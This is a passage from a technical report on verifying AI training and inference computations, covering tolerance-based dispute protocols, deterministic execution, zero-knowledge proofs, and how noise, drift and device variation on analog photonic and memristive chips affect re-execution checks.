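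Yao and colleagues set the second tolerance by measurement. They ran 50 inputs per model on four types of GPU, recorded how far apart each operator's outputs were, and multiplied the largest differences by three as a safety margin. For transformers, the architecture behind language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. For ResNet-152, an image classifier, the two were of similar size.

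The prover publishes a commitment to its result, and anyone who recomputes the result and finds a difference above the measured tolerance can start a dispute. The prover then divides the network into parts and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The challenger recomputes the parts and names the first one whose output is outside the tolerance. The prover divides that part in turn, and the process repeats until one operator is left, with inputs that both sides accept. This took 11 to 13 rounds with two parts per round and about three rounds with twelve. In the two-part version, the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times the computation of one forward pass.

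The last remaining operator is first checked against the theoretical bound. If it passes, a committee reruns it and votes on whether the result is within the measured tolerance. Nobody has to calculate how errors add up across the whole network, since the final check covers a single operator.

To measure misses, Yao and colleagues simulated a prover that knows all the tolerances and adds small errors throughout the network to change the model's answer. The table shows how often it succeeded. The rates are given as ranges because they varied with how far the false answer was from the model's original choice.

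| Tolerance | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, even when three times wider | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Theoretical, assuming errors partly cancel | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Theoretical, worst case | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% |

The measured tolerances caused no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.3 percent. The miss rates count only attacks that changed the model's answer, so a prover could still make smaller changes unnoticed.

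The system's deterministic software settings added 0.3 percent to the running time on Qwen3-8B. All these tests used FP32 inference. Yao and colleagues describe an extension to training, in which the two sides would first find the disputed step and then the disputed operator within it.

*TAO*'s theoretical check requires a worst-case rounding bound, and no standard sets one for analog noise. Analog noise is usually modeled as a bell curve, so very large errors are rare but possible. A verifier could still measure tolerances on analog chips, but they would be much wider. Typical differences between GPUs were 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, while a one percent error in an output near 1 is 10⁻². An error of that size is as large as the loosest theoretical bounds for Qwen3-8B, and some attacks on that model succeeded under the theoretical bounds. The verifier would need to test the statistical pattern of the errors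 as well as their size.

### What determinism would cost

Some designs, including Cankaya's, need an exact match. Critics object that requiring exact matches across a fleet of AI chips would be far more expensive than demonstrations on single models suggest. Exact repetition depends on the math libraries, the compiler, the communication between chips, the custom code and the data loading. A software update or a single nondeterministic component is enough to break it. Honest developers would also bear the cost, which would give them a reason to move their work to unmonitored chips.

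*EigenAI* (2026), a system for deterministic inference, requires operators to fix the exact versions of the GPU software and drivers, turn off automatic tuning, and ban atomic operations. The verifier then only has to compare two strings of bytes.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) measured how much deterministic settings slow training. On eight H100 chips, the settings slowed a Llama model with 7 billion weights by 1.6 percent on sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2 percent on sequences of 8,192. Most of the slowdown came from the backward pass through the attention layers.

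Large runs often split individual layers across several GPUs, which then add up their partial results at every layer. For large transfers, the deterministic settings for this step reduced bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the GPUs to hide much of the resulting delay by computing while they communicate. They propose a custom routine to remove the rest but haven't built it.

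Sampling saves work only for the verifier, although defenders of re-execution argue that both sampled and tolerance-based checks avoid most of this overhead. The prover doesn't know which segments the verifier will check, so all of them must be reproducible to the standard the check sets. A tolerance lowers that standard and therefore the prover's overhead. The objection that reproducibility adds too much overhead looks weak for inference, where *TAO* added 0.3 percent and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* needs records instead of slow settings. There is less evidence for training, and a test on eight GPUs is weak evidence of the overhead on a cluster of many thousands.

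Another option is to use integers instead of floating-point numbers, because integers add up to the same total in any order as long as the total doesn't overflow. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a language model gave identical outputs on ARM and x86-64 processors. That result was for inference, though, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no leading model whose main training used only 8-bit integers.

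### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a computation followed certain rules, without revealing anything else about the data. With one, the verifier wouldn't need the prover's data or a trusted cluster, but these proofs are slow to produce. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step of a small image classifier on 16 images. Their own method handled the same step in six seconds. For inference, *Seal, Then Sample* needed 13.9 hours for a single run of Llama-2-70B. Computing an integer version of the run took nearly all of that time, and sealing its 163 pieces and proving five of them took the last 21 minutes.

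Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think proofs for the largest training runs are possible within about three years. The prover would commit to its data, starting weights and procedure, make the training deterministic, and publish hashes of six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. Network taps like those in Cankaya's design would hash the traffic between machines so the prover couldn't fabricate a run. When the verifier picks a step, the prover would recompute it on GPUs and prove that a random sample of the values follows from the committed inputs. With 4,605 samples from a matrix, the chance of missing an error that affects one percent of its entries is about 10⁻²⁰.

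Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights. Proving one full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. But as of June 2026 nobody had produced such a proof for the backward pass of a full language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and they say they would have to redesign the protocol if this can't be done.

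On an analog machine, the prover couldn't recompute a step and get values that match its own hashes. Storing the original values would solve that, but the proof also has to show that each output follows from its inputs by an exact formula, and noisy outputs don't follow one exactly. The proof could at most show that the output is within some tolerance of the formula's result, and the verifier would still have to choose the tolerance.

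## Sources of noise, drift and device variation

To choose that tolerance, the verifier has to know how large an analog chip's errors are in an honest run and whether they recur when the chip repeats a step. The verifier can measure and correct for an error that recurs every time, but errors that change each time will make two honest runs differ even on the same chip.

An equation in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (2023) covers most of the errors in an electronic analog core. In simplified form, one output is

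*y* = *f*(Σⱼ (*w*ⱼ(*t*) + *σ*_w *ξ*ⱼ) *x*ⱼ + Δ) + *σ*_out *ξ*

The *x*ⱼ are the inputs. Each stored weight *w*ⱼ(*t*) includes its write error and changes with time. Each *ξ* is a random number drawn anew at every read, with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so *σ*_w is the size of the noise in a memory device and *σ*_out is the size of the noise in the output circuits. Δ is the error from wire resistance, and *f* describes how the circuits distort large signals.

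### Input conversion

The first error comes from rounding each digital input to a level of the digital-to-analog converter. An 8-bit converter that covers −1 to 1 has steps of 1/128. If the rounding errors are spread evenly over a step, their root-mean-square size is the step divided by √12, or 0.0023. A verifier can reproduce this rounding exactly on a digital computer. The converter's levels are also slightly off, by amounts that differ from chip to chip but hardly change over time.

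In a photonic core, the converter drives a modulator that transmits a fraction of the laser light. In a Mach–Zehnder modulator, this fraction follows cos²(*φ*/2), where *φ* is the phase difference between the two arms, so it isn't proportional to the input. In *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores*, Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues (2026) suggest correcting for this nonlinearity with a lookup table before the converter.

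The laser's brightness also fluctuates, an effect called relative intensity noise. One laser often feeds many branches of a chip, so their signals rise and fall together. *Comparative Robustness of Mach–Zehnder and Microring Photonic Matrix Multipliers* (Falkenberg, 2026) therefore simulates this noise as a shared error.

### Writing and holding a weight

An electronic core stores a weight by setting a device's conductance with electrical pulses, which rarely reach the target exactly. The resulting error, called write noise, differs each time the chip writes the weight and affects every product computed with it until the next write. *A memristor-based energy-efficient compressed sensing accelerator with hardware–software co-optimization for edge computing* (2025) describes a chip of resistive memory cells whose measured write errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 microsiemens. The chip's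 states ran from 2 to 20 microsiemens, so this was 2.5 percent of the highest state and 25 percent of the lowest.

A chip can reduce write noise by reading each device back and correcting it until it is close enough to its target. In *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026) did this on an IBM test array and brought the devices within 2 percent of their targets. These devices store a weight in the proportion of glassy to crystalline material. For analog memory chips in general, *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that write noise and converter rounding outweigh the other sources of noise.

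After writing, the conductance of a phase-change device slowly falls. The usual formula for this drift is

*G*(*t*) = *G*₀ · (*t*/*t*₀)^(−*ν*)

Here *G*₀ is the conductance at a time *t*₀ after writing, and *ν* is the drift coefficient. Syed and colleagues measured a median *ν* of 0.006 across 64 devices in their glassy state. With this coefficient, a conductance of 10 microsiemens one minute after writing falls to 9.57 one day after writing, because 1,440^(−0.006) is 0.957. It falls only another 0.4 percent over the second day. Conventional devices can have coefficients up to 20 times larger. With a coefficient of 0.06, the conductance would fall to 6.5 microsiemens in the first day.

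The drift coefficient varies with the device and with the stored value, so the chip cannot fully correct for drift by multiplying its outputs by one factor. Two devices with coefficients of 0.004 and 0.008 lose 2.9 and 5.7 percent in the first day, so a common correction leaves each of them about 1.5 percent off, in opposite directions. *Amorphous phase-change memory alloy with no resistance drift* (2025) reports a material that does not drift, though write noise would remain.

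Temperature changes the conductance too. Syed and colleagues measured an activation energy of about 0.10 electronvolts, which means the conductance changes by about 1.3 percent per kelvin near room temperature. A verifier that reads the same device when it is warmer would therefore get a different weight.

Many photonic chips store a weight as a phase set by a small heater. *Programming universal unitary transformations on a general-purpose silicon photonics platform* (Rausell-Campo, Pérez-López and Capmany Francoy, 2024) gives the phase as *θ* = *θ*₀ + *αI*², where *I* is the heater current. The offset *θ*₀ comes from small fabrication errors and differs between phase shifters. Rausell-Campo and colleagues also had to measure and correct the offsets along each path through the mesh on iPronics's Smartlight chip.

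Heat causes slower errors. Falkenberg gives silicon's thermo-optic coefficient as about 1.86 × 10⁻⁴ per kelvin. If one 100-micrometer arm of an interferometer is one kelvin warmer than the other arm, 1,550-nanometer light picks up a phase error of about 4.3 degrees. In the earlier two-beam example, a two-degree error was enough to change the converter's output. Warming both arms equally has no effect if they are identical.

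Heat from one heater can also reach neighboring weights, so reprogramming one weight can change others. The size of this thermal crosstalk depends on the chip's layout. The wavelength a microring filters also shifts with temperature, by tens of picometers per kelvin according to studies that Falkenberg cites. For comparison, a ring with a quality factor of 10,000 responds to a band only about 155 picometers wide.

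Other designs are steadier. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate*, measured an output error with a standard deviation of 0.05 percent over two hours on their ZEN-2 chip. A large training run can last for months, so this laboratory test doesn't show that the chip would stay stable throughout one.

### Multiplying and adding

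Reading a conductance adds noise even if the stored weight is perfectly steady. Thermal noise comes from the random motion of electrons and has the variance

*σ*² = 4*kTG* · Δ*f*

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the temperature and Δ*f* the bandwidth of the measurement. A 10-microsiemens device at 0.1 volts passes one microampere. In a read that lasts 10 nanoseconds, the bandwidth is about 50 megahertz and the thermal noise is about 2.9 nanoamperes, or 0.3 percent of the signal. A read a hundred times longer would cut this to 0.03 percent.

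Longer reads help less against 1/f noise, whose power is concentrated at low frequencies. This noise comes from slow random changes in the material, so successive readings tend to be off in the same direction. *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) fitted a noise model to measured currents from phase-change devices and found that read noise was higher for higher conductances and shorter reads.

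As the currents add up along a column, the resistance of the wire lowers the voltage across some devices. Suppose 100 devices each pass one microampere into a column with one ohm of wire between neighbors. The current in the wire rises from 1 to 100 microamperes along the column, and the voltage differs by about 5 millivolts from end to end. With inputs of 0.1 volts, the furthest device contributes about 5 percent too little current. The error depends on all the inputs and weights in the column, but it is the same whenever those inputs and weights are the same.

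Klein (2025) found a related problem when modeling the analog chip BrainScaleS-2 in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*. A sum on the chip can depend on how the numbers are grouped, as it can on GPUs. To repeat a calculation closely, a verifier would also need to know where on the chip each input and weight was.

In photonic chips that send many wavelengths through one waveguide, crosstalk between neighboring wavelengths increases with signal speed, because faster signals occupy a wider band. In Morison and colleagues' model, 4-bit precision limits the number of wavelengths times the symbol rate (inputs per second on each wavelength) to about 1.1 terahertz, which allows, for example, 32 wavelengths at 33 billion symbols per second.

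### Output conversion and effective bits

At the output, the ADC rounds a signal that already contains all these errors. Engineers express their total size in effective bits, the number of bits an ideal converter would need for its rounding error alone to be as large:

*B* = log₂(range / (√12 · *σ*))

Suppose the signal in the earlier 8-bit converter, which covered a range of 4, has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The converter then has about 5.9 effective bits, so the last two bits of its output are mostly noise. If the chip repeats the operation, it returns the same 8-bit number about 22 percent of the time. The chance that ten independent outputs all repeat is below one in a million.

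Many publications leave out the √12, which raises every precision figure by 1.79 bits. Morison and colleagues object that this overstates precision, because a converter whose steps are as wide as the standard deviation of the noise misreads about 60 percent of values. Adding converter bits stops helping beyond a certain point. In the photonic multiplier described in *LightMat-HP* (2026), bits beyond the effective number mostly represented noise and distortion.

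On a photonic chip, precision also depends on the optical power. A detector turns light into a current *I*, but photons arrive at random times. This causes shot noise, with a variance of 2*qI* · Δ*f*, where *q* is the charge of an electron. Morison and colleagues combine it with the other sources in a formula for the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the signal divided by that of the noise:

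SNR = *c* · *I*² / (*A*₀ + *A*₁*I* + *A*₂*I*²)

The constant *c* depends on the data and the modulators. *A*₀ contains the noise of the receiver's electronics, *A*₁ the shot noise, and *A*₂ the laser noise and the crosstalk between wavelengths. Since the current is proportional to the optical power, doubling the power quadruples the ratio when receiver noise dominates, which adds one effective bit, and doubles it when shot noise dominates, which adds half a bit. When laser noise or crosstalk dominates, more power does not improve the ratio.

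The table gives the noise, as a percentage of the average current, for a chip that runs at 10 billion symbols per second. The calculation assumes receiver noise of 20 picoamperes per square root of a hertz, laser noise of −155 decibels per hertz, full modulation, and no crosstalk or optical amplifiers.

| Average current | Receiver noise | Shot noise | Laser noise | Effective bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
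| 10 µA | 14% | 1.3% | 0.13% | 2.0 |
| 100 µA | 1.4% | 0.40% | 0.13% | 5.3 |
| 1,000 µA | 0.14% | 0.13% | 0.13% | 8.0 |

With unlimited power, this chip would reach 8.8 bits. Large chips usually can't deliver that much light to each detector because they split it among many paths. Optical amplifiers restore some of the power, but they add noise and their total output is limited.

Measured precision varies widely between chips. The fastest photonic designs are among the least precise. Morison and colleagues cite a 16-wavelength processor by Pappas and colleagues that reached 2.5 effective bits at 20 billion symbols per second and 1.7 at 32 billion. *Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor*, a 2026 conference abstract by Hamerly, describes a 256 × 256 photonic processor from the company Opticore.

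| Hardware | Effective bits | Measured or simulated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM phase-change array | Over 5 | Measured on matrix products | Syed and colleagues |
| Smartlight, silicon photonics | Over 5 | Measured on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 matrices | Rausell-Campo and colleagues |
| ZEN-2, lithium niobate photonics | 8.2 | Measured on 1.28 million single multiplications | Ren and colleagues |
| Opticore photonic processor | Up to 7 | Measured at 20 billion samples per second | Hamerly |
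| Most efficient lithium niobate designs | 2 to 4 | Simulated | Morison and colleagues |

The groups may define bits differently, so a difference of less than two bits between rows may mean little. At 8.2 bits, ZEN-2's typical error is about 0.1 percent of the full range if the definition includes the √12 factor and 0.3 percent if it doesn't. Either error would be far larger than the differences between GPUs that Yao and colleagues measured.

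### Updating a weight

Chips that store their weights in analog devices make further errors when they update them. To change a weight, the chip sends pulses that should each move it by a fixed step, Δ*w*_min. According to Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal Resistive Elements*, an upward pulse actually does this:

*w* ← *w* + Δ*w*_min · (*q*₊(*w*) + *σ*_c *ξ*)

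Here *q*₊(*w*) is the device's response to an upward pulse, which depends on the device's current weight, *w*. A downward pulse subtracts a step based on a separate response, *q*₋(*w*). The random part, *σ*_c, is typically 5 to 100 percent of the response. With 30 percent noise, an update of ten pulses has a random error of about one step, a tenth of the intended change.

The unequal responses cause a systematic error. In a simple device with upward and downward responses *q*₊ = 1 − *w* and *q*₋ = 1 + *w*, an upward pulse at *w* = 0.5 raises the weight by half a step and a downward pulse lowers it by one and a half. Ten pulses in each direction therefore lower the weight by about ten steps instead of canceling out. At *w* = 1, upward pulses have no effect.

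Devices also have a limited number of conductance levels. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines this number as the weight range divided by Δ*w*_min. It reports that resistive memory cells usually offer about 4 bits, or 16 levels, while training typically needs at least 8 bits. In the paper's simulations, a small digit classifier failed to converge with 20 or fewer levels.

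If a weight has 16 levels between −1 and 1, one pulse moves it by 0.125. If the gradient update is 0.001, the chip can send a pulse with a probability of 0.8 percent, which gives the right change on average. But the standard deviation of the change is 0.011, eleven times the intended change. If a digital generator chooses the pulses, the prover can record its seed and the verifier can replay the choices. But the seed doesn't determine how the device responds to each pulse, and these random responses affect later training steps.

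### What calibration and records can capture

How often an error changes matters most to a verifier. The verifier can calibrate for fixed errors (which may also help identify the chip), has to recalibrate repeatedly for errors that change slowly, and needs either a record or a statistical description of errors that differ at every operation. The table sorts the main sources of error into these three groups.

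| Source | When it changes | Calibration, record or statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven converter levels, curved modulator response | Fixed per chip | Calibration removes most of it |
| Wire resistance | Fixed per chip, but its effect depends on the data | Calibration removes most of it |
| Fabrication errors in phase | Fixed per chip | Calibration removes most of it |
| Unequal up and down updates | Fixed per device | Calibration can correct the average response |
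| Limited conductance levels | Fixed per device | Calibration can't add levels; a seed captures random pulse choices |
| Conductance drift | Slowly | Calibration removes it for a while; repeated readings track it |
| Temperature changes, thermal crosstalk | Slowly, or when heaters change | Calibration removes part; temperature and heater records capture part |
| Write noise and pulse noise | New at every write or pulse | Reading the weight back captures the result, apart from read noise |
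| 1/f noise | Partly slowly, partly at every read | Calibration removes the slowest part; only statistics describe the rest |
| Thermal noise and shot noise | New at every operation | Only statistics describe them |
| Laser intensity noise | New at every operation, shared between branches | A brightness monitor could record part; statistics describe the rest |

The ADC's output also reflects every error earlier in the signal chain, so recording it captures their combined effect even when nobody can separate the causes.

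Calibration itself relies on noisy measurements, and some corrections depend on one another. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (2026) describes a chip whose calibration also compensates for crosstalk between channels. The paper models the remaining errors with a simple normal distribution. A verifier could use this kind of model to simulate the chip.

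### Averaging repeated reads

Chips can reduce random errors by repeating a read and averaging the results. If each read has an independent error of size *σ*, the average of *n* reads has an error of *σ*/√*n*. Averaging a hundred reads with 1 percent noise reduces the noise to 0.1 percent, and each additional effective bit takes four times as many reads. Semenova and Brunner (2022), in *Noise mitigation strategies in physical feedforward neural networks*, derive the same rule for averaging several copies of an artificial neuron.

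Averaging leaves any bias unchanged. If a weight is 0.3 percent too high, the average settles on the wrong value however many reads the chip takes. Drift can make long averages worse, because the weight moves while the chip is reading it. Correlated errors are another limit. If every pair of reads has a correlation of *ρ*, the error of the average is

*σ* · √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

With a correlation of only 0.1, a hundred reads reduce the error by a factor of three instead of ten.

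Semenova and Brunner name power supplies and light sources as common causes of noise that many neurons share. They propose adding a "ghost" neuron that receives no input, so its output contains only noise. Subtracting that output from the other neurons' outputs removes the additive noise they all share but doubles the variance of their independent additive noise. In simulations, combining this subtraction with averaging improved the signal-to-noise ratio of a digit classifier fourfold.

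Averaging can help a verifier read the weights in an analog checkpoint, but it helps much less when the verifier re-executes a step. The prover's run contains the random error of a single read, with standard deviation *σ*. If the verifier reruns the operation once on an identical chip, the two results typically differ by 1.41*σ*. If it averages a hundred reruns, the average still typically differs from the prover's result by 1.005*σ*, because the prover's error remains. To reduce that error, the prover would have to average during training, and gaining one effective bit would require four reads per operation, which would take four times as long.

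## How errors build up over training updates

The gap between two honest runs at the end of a segment depends on how large the analog core's errors are compared with the update, and on whether those errors cancel, add up or grow from one step to the next.

### The error in one update

The forward and backward passes both use the analog core. Ren and colleagues define their ZEN-2 chip's 8.2 bits without the √12 factor, so its typical error was about 0.0067 on products between −1 and 1. If inputs and weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a typical product has a magnitude of about 0.33, and the error is 2 percent of that.

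Suppose that every layer of a 16-layer network adds an independent random error of 2 percent and passes on earlier errors without changing their relative size. The squares of independent errors add, so the network's output is off by 2 × √16 = 8 percent. The backward pass crosses the layers again and adds another error of almost 8 percent. The two errors combine in the same way, so the gradient of the first layer for a single example is off by about 11 percent.

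The percentage error in the gradient can be larger late in training, because the backward pass starts from the difference between the output and the right answer, which shrinks as the model improves. In the earlier example with one weight, the output was 2 and the right answer was 3, so a 1 percent error in the output caused a 2 percent error in the gradient. If the output had been 2.9, the same 1 percent error would have been 29 percent of the remaining difference.

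Averaging over a batch reduces random errors, but it may also shrink the gradient. If each example's gradient has an 11 percent random error, averaging over a batch of 256 divides the error by √256 = 16. When all the examples have the same gradient, this lowers the relative error to 0.7 percent. When their gradients point in unrelated directions, the average gradient also shrinks by a factor of 16, so the relative error stays at 11 percent. Real batches fall somewhere in between.

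Errors that the whole batch shares don't average out across its examples. If the chip loads its weights once per batch, the write noise in those weights distorts every example's gradient in a similar way. The noise changes each time the weights are loaded, so its effects can still cancel over many steps. A converter with slightly wrong gain makes the same error at every step, so that error doesn't cancel.

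The last part of the budget is the write error. If the master copy of the weights is digital and uses 32-bit numbers, rounding changes an update of 0.001 to a weight near 1 by at most 0.006 percent, and the verifier can reproduce that rounding exactly.

Writing to analog devices is much less precise. Li and colleagues show that the random error of a pulsed update averages zero and has a variance proportional to the learning rate times the smallest weight step, Δ*w*_min. If the chip chooses at random whether to send a pulse, an intended change *d* smaller than one step has a typical error, as a multiple of *d*, of

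√(Δ*w*_min/*d* − 1)

For the earlier update of 0.001, the error is eleven times the intended change on a device with 16 levels and about as large as the intended change on one with 1,000 levels. The table also includes the noise of the pulses themselves, assumed to be 30 percent. All figures are percentages of the intended update.

| Source of error | Digital weights | Analog weights, 1,000 levels | Analog weights, 16 levels |
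|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, one example | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Backward pass, one example | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Gradient, averaged over 256 examples | 0.7–11% | 0.7–11% | 0.7–11% |
| Rounding | 0.006% | – | – |
| Random choice of pulses | – | 100% | 1,110% |
| Pulse noise | – | 42% | 340% |

The gradient error dominates when the weights are digital, and the write error dominates when they are analog.

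### Analog gradient descent

The write error also has a systematic part, which comes from the unequal responses to upward and downward pulses. Wu, Rasch and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Gradient-based Training on Analog In-memory Computing*, describe training on such devices with the update

*w* ← *w* − *ηg* − (*η*/*τ*) · |*g*| · *w*

Here *g* is the noisy gradient, and *τ* is the weight at which the device stops responding to further pulses in the same direction. The first two terms are ordinary gradient descent. The third pulls the weight toward zero, whatever the sign of the gradient. Zero is this device's symmetric point, the weight at which it responds equally to pulses in either direction.

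Gradients vary from batch to batch, so they keep moving a weight up and down even when it is at its best value. These movements cancel on average with digital weights, but with analog weights each one also brings the weight a little closer to zero. Suppose *τ* is 1, the loss is ½(*w* − 0.5)², so the best weight is 0.5, and the gradient at each step is randomly 0.5 too high or too low. The average pull on the weight toward zero is 0.5*ηw*, while the true gradient pulls it toward 0.5 by *η*(0.5 − *w*), so the two balance at *w* = 1/3. A lower learning rate weakens both equally, so it doesn't bring the weight closer to 0.5.

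Wu and colleagues found the same in a simulated least-squares problem. Each time they halved the learning rate, the digital run ended closer to the solution, but the analog run did not. They also prove that the average squared length of the gradient can stay as high as 4*σ*²*S*, however long training lasts, and construct a case in which it does. Here *σ*² is the variance of the gradient noise, and *S* is the average over the run of

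(*m*²/*τ*²) / (1 − *m*²/*τ*²)

where *m* is the largest weight at each step. If *m* is half of *τ*, *S* is 1/3. At nine tenths of *τ*, it is 4.3. For devices with few levels, Li and colleagues add another lasting error, which is proportional to Δ*w*_min.

The 2025 extension by Wu and colleagues covers devices with other response curves:

*w* ← *w* − *ηg* · *F*(*w*) − *η*|*g*| · *G*(*w*)

*F* is the average of the downward and upward responses, (*q*₋ + *q*₊)/2, and *G* is half their difference, (*q*₋ − *q*₊)/2. The last term works like a hidden penalty on weights far from the symmetric point. Training on the simple device above minimizes the loss plus Σ*w*²/(2*τ), where Σ is the average size of the gradient noise. In the example, Σ is 0.5, and minimizing ½(*w* − 0.5)² + 0.25*w*² again gives 1/3.

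A verifier that reran this training with ordinary gradient descent would end near 0.5 and reject an honest prover. The verifier has to include the device's response curves in the rerun, and any error in those curves biases every step in the same direction.

### Tiki-Taka's second array

Tiki-Taka, a training algorithm that Gokmen and Haensch proposed in 2020, removes the lasting error by collecting the gradients in a second analog array, *p*:

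*p* ← *p* + *βg* − (*β*/*τ*) · |*g*| · *p*

*w* ← *w* − *ηp* − (*η*/*τ*) · |*p*| · *w*

Here *β* is the learning rate of the second array, *p*, which starts at zero. The chip adds each gradient to *p*, then reads *p* and uses it to update the main array, *w*. The devices in *p* also drift toward zero, but this does no harm because the gradients average zero once training has found a good solution, so zero is the right value for *p*.

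The main array now receives small, smoothed updates instead of the raw gradients, and these smaller updates weaken its own pull toward zero. Suppose in the example that *w* has reached 0.5 and both learning rates are 0.1. Plain analog gradient descent then moves *w* toward zero by 0.025 per step on average, while the first step of Tiki-Taka moves it by 0.0025.

Wu and colleagues' 2024 proof shows that Tiki-Taka converges to a point where the gradient is exactly zero if the gradients are noisy enough and the weights stay away from their limits. The 2025 paper extends this result to other response curves, for losses with a single minimum, if the second array's symmetric point is at zero. Designers can set this point to zero by subtracting a reference array. In a simulation that broke this condition by moving the symmetric point by up to 30 percent of *τ*, Tiki-Taka performed worse than plain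 analog gradient descent.

For a verifier, the second array doubles the analog state. Each checkpoint needs readings of both *w* and *p*, and both have read and write errors.

### Good models by different paths

Tiki-Taka's convergence proof is about the size of the gradient, and many different sets of weights can have a gradient of zero. For example, a model with two weights and the loss ½(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)² has zero loss at both (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6), which are 0.71 apart. Training corrects errors in the sum of the weights but not errors that raise one weight and lower the other by the same amount, so those errors build up from step to step.

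Similar accuracy is weak evidence that two runs followed the same path. Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated fine-tuning ResNet-18, an image classifier, three times on CIFAR-10. With Tiki-Taka, accuracy averaged 94.8 percent with a standard deviation of 0.09 points, close to the 95.4 percent of digital training. Plain analog gradient descent averaged 84.5 percent with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. These figures don't measure the distance between the runs' weights.

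Networks can learn even when their passes are very noisy. Kolesnikov and Semenova (2025), in *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning*, simulated a small digit classifier whose 20 hidden neurons have outputs between 0 and 1. They added independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.45 during training and removed it for the test. Accuracy was close to 90 percent, the same as after training without noise. With a standard deviation of 1, it was only about 60 percent.

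In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how much a single disturbance can change a training run. They copied a partly trained ResNet-20, disturbed the weights of one copy, and trained both copies with identical data and random choices. At the start of training, disturbing the weights by 0.01 percent of their initial size, or changing just one weight, led the copies to different solutions, meaning that the loss rose along the straight line between them. Both copies still classified images about equally well.

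This sensitivity fell sharply within the first 0.5 percent of training. By the halfway point, only disturbances as large as 10 percent of the initial weights had a measurable effect of this kind. Wider, shallower networks and a slower initial increase in the learning rate also reduced the early sensitivity but didn't remove it. Fine-tuning an image model was usually more stable than training from scratch, but longer pretraining made some language models less stable. Analog noise disturbs every step rather than one, including the sensitive early ones, so a verifier should expect its worst mismatches at the beginning of a run.

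### Growth over many steps

Suppose the gradient doesn't change when the weights shift slightly, so each error stays in the weights. After *k* steps, the distance from an error-free run is the length of the sum of the *k* errors. If the errors are independent, average zero and have length *e*, their squares add up to *ke*², which gives a distance of *e*√*k*. A bias of length *b* in the same direction at every step gives a distance of *kb*.

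For example, suppose every update has length *u* and a random error of 10 percent, near the top of the range for digital weights. After 100 steps, each run is 0.1*u* × √100 = 1*u* from the error-free run. Two noisy runs have independent errors, so the distance between them is √2 times as large, or about 1.4*u*. Over the same steps, the weights move 10*u* if the updates point in random directions and 100*u* if they all point the same way. A 2 percent difference in bias between the two machines adds 2*u*.

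| Steps | Random error | Bias | Both | Compared with movement, random directions | Compared with movement, aligned updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14*u* | 0.02*u* | 0.14*u* | 14% | 14% |
| 100 | 1.4*u* | 2*u* | 2.4*u* | 24% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 4.5*u* | 20*u* | 20*u* | 65% | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 14*u* | 200*u* | 200*u* | 200% | 2.0% |

Random errors shrink relative to the movement as a segment of aligned updates gets longer. If the updates point in random directions, random errors grow at the same rate as the movement, and the bias eventually exceeds both. The table assumes that the bias has a fixed direction. If one machine instead makes every update 2 percent too long, the bias is always 2 percent of the movement, or 0.2*u* after 100 updates in random directions. A bias that both machines share cancels out when their results are compared.

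In a real run, the gradient does change with the weights. If *h* is the curvature of the loss in some direction, a deviation *D* in that direction changes at each step according to

*D* ← (1 − *ηh*) · *D* + new error

Training brings the two runs closer together where the loss curves upward (*h* is positive), as long as *ηh* is below 2, and pushes them apart where the loss curves downward (*h* is negative). The next table repeats the 100-step example with the same curvature in every direction.

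| *ηh* | Random error between two runs | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (bowl) | 0.93*u* | 1.3*u* |
| 0 (flat) | 1.4*u* | 2*u* |
| −0.01 (gentle ridge) | 2.5*u* | 3.4*u* |
| −0.05 (steeper ridge) | 58*u* | 52*u* |

In a bowl with *ηh* = 0.01, the random error levels off at about 1*u* and the bias at 2*u*, however long the segment is. On a ridge, both grow exponentially. Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between their copies did not grow exponentially over training, so real runs probably don't stay on steep ridges for long. They can't fully explain the growth they did find, so a verifier would do better to measure growth on honest runs than to calculate it from the curvature.

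### Training experiments on analog hardware

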